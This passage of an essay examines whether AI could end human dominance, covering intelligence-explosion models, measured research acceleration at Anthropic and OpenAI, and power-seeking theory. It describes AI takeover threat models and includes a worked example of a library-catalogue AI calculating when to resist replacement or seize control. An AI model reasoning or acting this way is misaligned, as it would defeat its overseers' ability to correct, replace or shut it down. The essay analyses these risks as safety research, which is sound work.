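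Increasing a group's size also helps less than one might think. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews research on group size and finds that cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population. If that held for AI, going from a thousand copies to a million would add about as much as going from a million to a billion. Some large groups are less innovative than small ones, and theoretical work suggests that how a population is organised matters more than its size. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the best arrangement was a large population whose members were only partly connected. This is easier to arrange with AI copies than with people, since a company can decide which copies can exchange information.

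AI would also arrive in a world where humans already have a culture. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, Ngo argued that culture changed human prospects so sharply because humans had no other intelligent species to learn it from. He expected AI's effects to grow more smoothly, because people will do whatever it can't yet do. This means people can use each new AI to strengthen their own position before the next one arrives. Gorillas had no such advantage, since they got nothing from the invention of the spear.

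I doubt Henrich's account would reassure anyone worried about AI. It gives less reason to fear a lone genius machine, but more reason to fear a large, well-organised population of ordinary general AIs.

### Intelligence without dominance

For most of their history, humans were intelligent but had little power. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but it spread across the globe only in the last 60,000 years or so. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, the things people made weren't obviously more complex than those made by animals with far less intelligence and no cultural learning. An observer 100,000 years ago would have had little reason to expect humans to dominate the planet.

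Something other than bigger brains may have caused the change. Derex and Boyd suggest that it could have begun when separate groups of people started dealing with one another differently. If so, intelligence gave humans the potential for dominance, but they took a long time to realise it. An AI trained on human knowledge would skip much of that wait, so the human delay is weak evidence that AI would take long too.

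The premise is harder to apply to other animals. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but, as Carlsmith points out, they have never controlled what happens to mice. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom attributes the power of humans to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replies in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relationship between a superintelligence and humans to be like that between humans and mice, but Davis asks what would happen if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

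One reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, accuses him of confusing intelligence with brain size. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't deal with the chimpanzees, who really are more intelligent than mice. A better answer is that extra intelligence brought little power until it was enough for knowledge to accumulate, and then brought a lot. General AI would already be past that point. Nobody knows whether there is another such jump in power above the human level, or whether being much more intelligent than a well-organised human society brings only modest gains.

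Intelligence gives humans far less than complete control over other species. Microbes have no minds, but they can still do people great harm. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years and was declared eradicated only in 1980, and tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year. Neither disease ended human dominance.

Butterick says he meets people more intelligent than himself all the time and isn't afraid of them. He fears something that could turn people into domesticated animals, and he sees no reason why it would have to be intelligent. He imagines a "brutally stupid" system, something like an advertising network gone wrong, that gains influence by shaping what people believe. If such a system could control what most people believed and did, human decisions would no longer determine much. His scenario is speculative, but it means that keeping AI below human intelligence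 wouldn't guarantee that humans stayed in charge.

Clever people also regularly take orders from less clever ones. Physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided whether to use it. Intelligence therefore does not bring power in any simple way. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, replied on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he had in mind the gap between a person and a mouse or an ant, not the one between Einstein and an average person.

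That answer works only if AI gets that far ahead. The first general AI will by definition be close to the human level, where the example of the physicists is still relevant. A physicist who wanted to rule a country would need the cooperation of thousands of people, most of whom would have different aims. A general AI could have thousands of copies of itself, and if they shared its aims, it might find allies more easily. So it could be more dangerous than an equally intelligent person.

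### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith's main objection to the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while people can control much of how they build AI. An AI company chooses what to train a model on, tests it before release, and can retrain or delete it. It can also wait until it understands one model before building a more capable one. People have also been writing about the danger from machines since Butler, whereas gorillas had no idea what was happening to them.

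AI will also depend on people to build chips and run power stations, whereas early humans never depended on gorillas in this way. Butterick expects a dominating AI would therefore use people as its instruments, since they are plentiful and easy to manipulate. If he is right, this dependence protects human lives more than it protects human control.

The usual reply is that design helps only if people get it right. Russell thinks there is very little chance that people can describe what they want completely and correctly. A highly competent machine pursuing a slightly wrong objective is enough to cause disaster, even if it develops no wishes of its own. He compares this to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two, except that with a sufficiently powerful machine, people might not get the chance to undo their mistake.

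The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what humans would be like if ants had successfully aligned them with ants. He writes imaginary memoirs by these humans. In the first, a man building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, grabs his spear and rushes off to kill an anteater, with little thought for his own safety. Conitzer tries several kinds of ant-friendly human and finds none completely satisfactory. The example is a little unfair to people, who, unlike ants, can explain what they want to an AI that understands their language.

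Davis is much more optimistic. He considers ethics one of the easier problems in AI, because a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand their morals anyway. He suggests telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specifies dead people so that the AI can't change their minds. Davis finds it hard to see why an AI that understood morality would be difficult to make moral. But a con artist also understands what the victim would object to. The AI has to care about morality as well as understand it, and its makers have to be able to tell whether it cares.

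The word "design" also overstates how much control developers have over AI. They have far more than gorillas had over human evolution, but less than an engineer has over a bridge. Engineers train a model by keeping the changes that produce better results, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training therefore has something in common with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Carlsmith finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" for this reason.

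History has no good precedent for people deliberately creating something that can outthink them. Evolution produced a species that could outthink all the others, but nobody directed the process. Breeders shaped dogs and cattle on purpose and have stayed in control of them, but those animals had no prospect of outwitting their breeders. Companies and states come closer, since people set them up and they can do far more than any individual. But Carlsmith notes that they remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values, because they are made of people.

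The gorillas' fate shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one without anyone planning it, so being dominant now doesn't guarantee that humans will stay dominant. But this single case doesn't show that humans are likely to lose control to AI. Nobody shaped early humans' aims or could have stopped their rise, whereas people may be able to do both with AI, and these differences are the most likely to decide the outcome. The claim that humans will probably lose control therefore needs evidence about AI itself.

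Ngo still thinks the possibility deserves serious effort, and borrows an example from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people would have good reason to prepare, even if they doubted the message or thought the aliens might be friendly. Ngo warns against using this argument to justify work on a risk far below 1 percent, since a figure that low would probably mean the idea itself was confused. The example also leaves out the best reason for hope, which is that people build the AI themselves, as Carlsmith points out.

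## Whether AI would quickly move far beyond human level

Whether general AI would quickly become far more capable than humans depends on what happens when AI does the research that improves AI. If each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year or two. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, AI might stay near human level for decades. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, says progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically.

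### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it would probably be built before 2000.

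Good's argument doesn't establish how large or how fast the improvements would be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, just as Good expected, but the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent.

Good also began with a machine already far above human level. Modern versions of the argument begin with AI that only matches human AI researchers, so they need an explanation of how that AI becomes superintelligent.

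### When each improvement speeds up the next

In the modern argument, the quality of AI software means how much useful work it gets out of the same chips. The assumption is that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software quality. Cumulative effort must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double quality, so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.

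If AI does all the research, better software also means more research. Twice the quality lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, or run the same number twice as fast. The next doubling then takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the AI researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes about 4.2 months and the third takes 3. Infinitely many doublings would take 6/(1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. Software can't double infinitely many times, but the pace would keep rising until something ran out.

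If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the one before and takes twice as long. The first takes six months, the second a year and the third two years.

| Value of *r* | Time for each doubling | Software 32 times better after | Software about 1,000 times better after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times the last | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times the last | 2 years | 3 years |
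| 1 | Same as the last | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice the last | 15.5 years | 511 years |

An explosion in the strict sense requires *r* to be above 1. But even if *r* is exactly 1 and the pace of improvement never rises, software still becomes about a thousand times better in five years, so AI could far surpass humans without an explosion.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI that does its own research, so estimates come from the history of human research, and they vary widely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that software has a maximum quality and that *r* falls as software approaches it. Their model gave roughly a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 percent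 chance that it would compress more than ten. Their range for *r* includes values at which progress would accelerate and values at which it would slow, so the history of research doesn't settle which would happen.

### Experiments need chips

The formula treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out, researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

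progress = labour^0.55 × chips^0.45

If a company doubles both its labour and its supply of chips, progress is twice as fast. If AI doubles only the labour, progress is about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast.

This can keep the loop from speeding up progress. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above about 1.8. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take more than four years instead of 20 months. If *r* is 1.5, which would be enough for an explosion if only labour mattered, each doubling takes 8 percent longer than the last.

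Greenblatt's model may still overestimate the pace of progress, because it allows extra labour to speed up progress without limit. Suppose testing an important idea takes a month, and a company has enough chips to test ten ideas at once. Once it has enough AI researchers to choose the ten tests well and prepare them, another million would barely speed up progress.

Choosing experiments well could help a lot, though. A very good researcher can learn from a small experiment what others would learn only from a big one, and can stop a hopeless experiment early. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies also keep buying more chips, although factories can't make them as fast as companies can copy software. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it. It is hard to tell from past data how much it would slow the loop, because the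 numbers of researchers and chips have grown together.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to unreleased models' test scores and data on computing power, and could interview about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

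METR's main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because the tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

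METR's team had expected little acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and some other input would have to grow a great deal to compensate. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers rather than by working alone.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system. People are poor judges of how much AI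 helps them. In a trial from early 2025, programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them faster. METR (2026) believes AI was probably speeding such programmers up a year later.

Even a true twelvefold gain for individuals wouldn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. If AI instantly does nine-tenths of a researcher's work, the last tenth still takes as long as before, so the researcher can be at most ten times as fast. The researcher may then have to wait for chips. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from a measurable eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors add each day. If code is useful mainly in combination with other work, this increase means that writing code has become at least 23 times as fast and researchers now spend most of their time on other work. Kwa calculated that AI was probably making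 each researcher more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Anthropic also uses chips for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to give them more chips to keep them busy. Counting those chips separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One could reply that the company would not have wanted the extra chips without the AI. But if Tadepalli is right, the doubling relied on extra chips, which AI can't copy, so it is weaker evidence for a loop that could run by itself.

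A change in how companies build AI could also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of its four measures were best fitted by one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and the fourth showed no acceleration. Switching to a better method raises the pace once, not repeatedly as a feedback loop would. The switch to reasoning models can't explain everything METR found, because they were already in use for part of METR's comparison period. METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025.

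Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling these disputes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the redacted details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

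A single doubling of the pace is also weak evidence about *r*. When a company adds a large amount of AI labour, research speeds up at first whether *r* is 2 or 0.5. The difference appears later, when the improved models either find the next improvements sooner or have difficulty finding any. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times as it learned more.

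### What AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

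Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so these percentages don't come from a fixed test. Staff may have become better at picking suitable tasks, as the company warns in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). They may also have started giving the agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Others complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced work that needed close checking. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas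 for long.

By October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The pace of AI progress has increased far less. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that by OpenAI's own tracking the best models have gained 16.4 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and overlapping periods, so the 17 percent difference is only a rough guide to how much progress has sped up. Most of the growth in agents' work is also too recent to have had much effect on finished models.

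OpenAI expects the work still done by humans to matter more as AI takes over the rest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company sees computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible limits. OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

### Laboratory staff and academics disagree

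Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, in which AI would get better at programming and then at AI research. Academics were more sceptical, and more of them expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

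Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers had watched AI improve up close and had seen earlier objections fail. Academics remembered decades of broken promises in AI and noted that the companies need to impress investors. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could make someone look like a crackpot. Some company researchers admitted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

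Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through personal recommendations and contacts, so the sample is too small and selective for its proportions to represent the whole field. The interviews also predate the progress of 2026. The company researchers were right that AI would soon do a lot of the practical work. The academics' doubts about AI's ability to come up with ideas have proved less accurate in mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems, than in AI research, where people at OpenAI still have most of the ideas.

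### The case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against Good's conclusion. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until it was many times that of humans. He thinks this claim is extraordinary because the acceleration would have to last through many improvements. He also thinks its defenders, including Good and Bostrom, have not given nearly enough evidence for it.

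Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the usual growth in the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, AI researchers would have to become much more productive just to keep progress steady.

But the same example can support the other side. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the result, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but so slowly that if chips had been doing the research, progress would have exploded. Historical estimates suggest that *r* is much lower for AI software than for chips. Still, the argument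 against an explosion requires ideas to get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Thorstad also argues that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that chips, energy and the laws of physics set limits. These points are hard to deny, and a long enough intelligence explosion would certainly reach such limits, but people disagree about how far AI could get first. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than AI uses now, but nobody knows how much further software could improve.

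His most interesting objection is that large gains in computing power may bring only small gains in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady improvement. So an AI that used a thousand times as much computing power might be only somewhat cleverer.

How small that gain is depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings rise steadily as computing power multiplies, but a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above scores about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating can therefore produce overwhelming superiority over an opponent who doesn't improve. In weather forecasting, where there is no opponent, a thousand times as much computation extends useful forecasts by a few days. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and human dominance depends on what AI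 could do against people, whatever its rating.

Toby Ord also thinks that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion. He still expects transformative AI, with a median date of 2038, so someone can reject the explosion without expecting slow progress or a distant date. "Probably" also leaves a substantial chance that he is wrong. If the chance of an explosion is one in four, the premise that AI will *quickly* surpass humans is more likely false than true, but much too likely to ignore.

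The evidence from 2026 counts against the view, common only two years earlier, that AI can't speed up AI research. It counts much less against Thorstad, because a doubled pace falls far short of the long acceleration he doubts. AI could easily double or triple the speed of research and then run short of chips or ideas. The evidence shows at most that the loop has started, and nobody knows how long it will run.

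### Speed, mistakes and rivals

A slow rise gives people time to find and correct mistakes. If a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its makers can fix it before building a model capable enough to exploit the flaw. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it.

Outside reviewers are already struggling to keep up with AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, and at twice the old pace those 16 weeks contained about 32 weeks'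 worth of progress. If progress were ten times the old pace, a review that took as long would describe models about three years out of date by the old standard.

The speed of progress also affects whether a company with a small lead can pull far ahead of the rest. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, automate AI research in the same way and each takes six months to double the quality of its software for the first time, but Birch starts six months later. If *r* is 1, Alder's software stays twice as good as Birch's. If *r* is 0.5, the gap narrows, and after five years Alder is only 10 percent ahead. If *r* is 2, Alder's software is twice as good as Birch's after 6 months, seven times as good after 17, and more than a hundred times as good after 20.

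Birch might steal Alder's methods, hire its staff or learn from its products. Secrecy would make each of these harder. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep their best research AI for themselves. They thought companies would do this partly to avoid helping competitors and partly because the chips would be more valuable for research than for serving customers. One former company researcher feared that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

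If Alder's managers remained in control of its AI, humans would still be dominant, though most humans might have no say. If they lost control, nobody else would have an AI able to resist it. In the slower cases, other companies and governments would have AI of similar ability and could use it to detect and oppose a takeover attempt. That protection would fail if all the AIs had the same flaw or worked together.

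Companies can also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, and that Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. METR's estimate describes Anthropic's pace one month later. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and a lead is worth more when the loop runs faster.

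### Human-level AI in millions of copies

If the loop fades early, AI might stay near human level for many years, but companies could still run an enormous number of copies. A person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a million copies that never stop would do the work of 4.2 million people, even if each copy thought no faster than a person.

No single copy's thoughts would be beyond human understanding, so an expert could read any copy's work and judge whether it was sound. That would make oversight much easier than with a superintelligence, but no one could read every copy's work. If checking each copy's daily output took 20 minutes, checking a million copies would take more than 40,000 people working eight hours a day. Companies would probably use AI for most of the checking, and people would depend on those AI checkers being honest.

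The growth of such a workforce would be limited because each copy needs chips and electricity. By Erdil's estimate, Nvidia's chips in 2024 matched only about four million brains. Governments could also see the growth by counting data centres. Rival companies would have workforces of their own, and a lead of a few months would seldom be decisive.

Humans could lose their dominance even if no single AI moved far beyond human level. If human-level AIs did most of the research, ran most companies and advised most governments, they could together be far more capable than the people they worked for. The premise that AI would quickly surpass humans would then be true only of the AIs as a group. The change would probably take years rather than weeks, because people would have to build the data centres and hand over the work.

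AI would also be unlikely to stay at human level for long under these conditions. A company with a million AIs that can do research capably could put many of them to work on improving AI. They would fail to push AI past human level only if the remaining ideas were extremely hard to find, or if running them left too few chips for their experiments.

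## Whether a more capable AI would seek control

An AI could be far more capable than people and still leave the important decisions to them. The argument that AI will end human dominance therefore needs its fourth premise, that the AI would have aims that conflict with human aims and would seek control. The usual defence of this premise is that power is useful for achieving almost any aim, so an AI with almost any aim would have a reason to seek power, even if it didn't hate people or enjoy power.

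### Why almost any aim is a reason to seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers acted to prevent this.

Bostrom (2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as a means to them. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI can't work towards its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then work towards something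 else. It has a reason to acquire computers, energy and materials because they help with most projects. None of this requires feelings. Bostrom points out that most adults have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Giving an AI a modest goal is less of a protection than it seems. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI will go on checking as long as doing so has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

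Bostrom allows for exceptions. An AI with equally powerful rivals may find that seizing resources does it more harm than good. An AI whose goals others can inspect may even choose to change those goals so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

### From a library catalogue to a conflict with humanity

Suppose a national library trains an AI to look after its catalogue, and the AI ends up with the single aim of keeping the number of errors as low as possible, now and in the future. This aim leads to a conflict with people only if several other things are also true.

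An AI that corrects a library's catalogue would have a reason to seek control only if it planned ahead. If it only corrects the record in front of it, what happens next year doesn't affect its choices. If it does plan, it can work out that new errors will keep appearing, and that the catalogue will be more accurate if the AI keeps running and has more computing power. There is still no conflict, because it can ask the librarians for a bigger budget.

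A conflict starts when the librarians want something else, such as spending the money on books or replacing the AI with a faster and less careful one. The AI then has a reason to resist, though it might only argue its case. It would go further only if the errors mattered more to it than the librarians' wishes or the law.

Resisting a few librarians is also very different from taking over the world. But the librarians could call the police, and the government could cut off the electricity. To be safe from all of them, the AI would need control over everyone able to stop it, and only this need turns the goal of keeping an accurate catalogue into a reason to seek control over humanity.

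Even then, the AI would try to take control only if it expected the attempt to be worth the risk. Suppose it scores the future from 0 to 100 by how accurate the catalogue is. It expects a score of 95 if it obeys, 99 if it takes control, and 0 if it tries and fails, because people would then delete it. An attempt with a probability *p* of success has an expected score of 99*p*, so the AI should try only if *p* is above about 96 percent. But if the librarians are about to install a replacement that would lower the score to 5, the AI should try if *p* is above about 5 percent.

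Now suppose that training also gave the AI some respect for people's wishes, so that it subtracts 50 points for any attempt to take control. In the first case it will never try, even if it is certain to succeed. When it faces replacement, it will still try if *p* is above 56 percent. Partly successful training could therefore prevent most attempts at control, but not all.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

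In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of this argument. They model the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

An AI might be able to either let people switch it off for good or stay on and settle in state A, B or C. If it maximises its average reward over the long run, it should go to whichever of these four states has the highest reward and stay there. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to stay on. If the AI could settle in any of a thousand states by staying on, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,001.

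Turner and colleagues proved that this kind of result holds in any environment with certain symmetries. For any choice of rewards, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the larger set of final states as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to let a ghost kill the player straight away, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve many different goals, and prove that keeping options open tends to increase it.

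The theorem doesn't by itself predict what a trained AI will do. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its world, and they acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many agents that are not optimal. The extension mainly requires that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

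A trained AI may also pursue something other than its reward. Developers use rewards to change an AI's behaviour, and the AI may learn any aim that led to good results during training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only to the extent that they optimise the reward used to train them.

The word "most" is also misleading because the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Factories usually assemble bicycles correctly, even though there are far more wrong ways to do it, because they don't choose at random. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorem leaves out designers' choices. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to choose a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful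 power-seeking.

Finally, avoiding shutdown is a much weaker form of control than ruling the world. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal agents would often gather resources at the expense of others, but haven't proved it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that most goals favour power. Tarsney drops the assumptions about rewards and assumes only that an agent picks the option with the best expected result by its own ranking of outcomes. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that this often isn't enough to predict an agent's choice. If one option can lead to outcomes A or B and another to C or D, the better option depends entirely on the goal. But a third option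 that lets the agent choose freely among all four is at least as good as the others for any goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It therefore predicts little about today's AI and more about an AI that could realistically take over.

### LeCun's objection and the reply

Yann LeCun thinks the argument that a more capable AI would seek control confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence is only a means of achieving goals, and that in animals the goals came from natural selection. People tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. Yet male Asian elephants fight for dominance, while females live in close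 groups without a clear hierarchy. AI didn't evolve, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for it to have a survival instinct or a desire to rule. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," LeCun says in a report by ThePrint, adding that people won't do that.

*The Selfish Machine* applies the same objection to Russell's gorilla problem. Natural selection shaped both gorillas and the humans who displaced them, so their history may be a poor guide to AI, which natural selection didn't shape.

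Bostrom agrees with LeCun that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, so a very intelligent AI needn't be ambitious, but he adds that it needn't be kind or wise either. It could also seek control as a means to another goal. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, points out that even animals often dominate others to get food or mates. The library's AI has no survival instinct, and resists replacement only because its replacement would make more mistakes.

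LeCun's point still matters because people sometimes pursue power for its own sake, and some risk their lives for it. An AI without this desire would seek control only when it expected control to help it achieve another goal, and the library's AI had almost no reason to try while obedience was worth 95 points. But language models may pick up some of the motives evolution gave people, because they learn from human writing, much of which is about people who wanted power.

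### Whether AI would rather cooperate

Even if an AI's aims differed from people's, it might not fight them for control. Species with different aims usually find some other arrangement. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and most people never think about plankton. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily change this. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also be better at trading with people or staying out of their way, and both might take fewer resources than a war.

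This is a good reason to doubt that conflict would usually result, but cooperation of this kind lasts only while both sides benefit. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only for its own ends would turn against people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Robots that could do people's work would remove one of the AI's main reasons to cooperate. An AI would also find it difficult to avoid people if it ran in their data centres, used their electricity and knew they could switch it off. Even an AI that was indifferent to people could kill them, as people have killed off many rainforest species they never meant to harm.

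The objection is stronger against the prediction that AI would cause human extinction than against the prediction that it would end human dominance. Humans could do well under an AI that made decisions for them, as bees can under a beekeeper who decides where to put the hive.

Even if each AI is unlikely to try to take control, one of many might. If companies trained 1,000 different AIs and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of trying, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would try. The attempt would still have to succeed, and the other AIs might help to stop it.

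### Why training may not produce the intended aims

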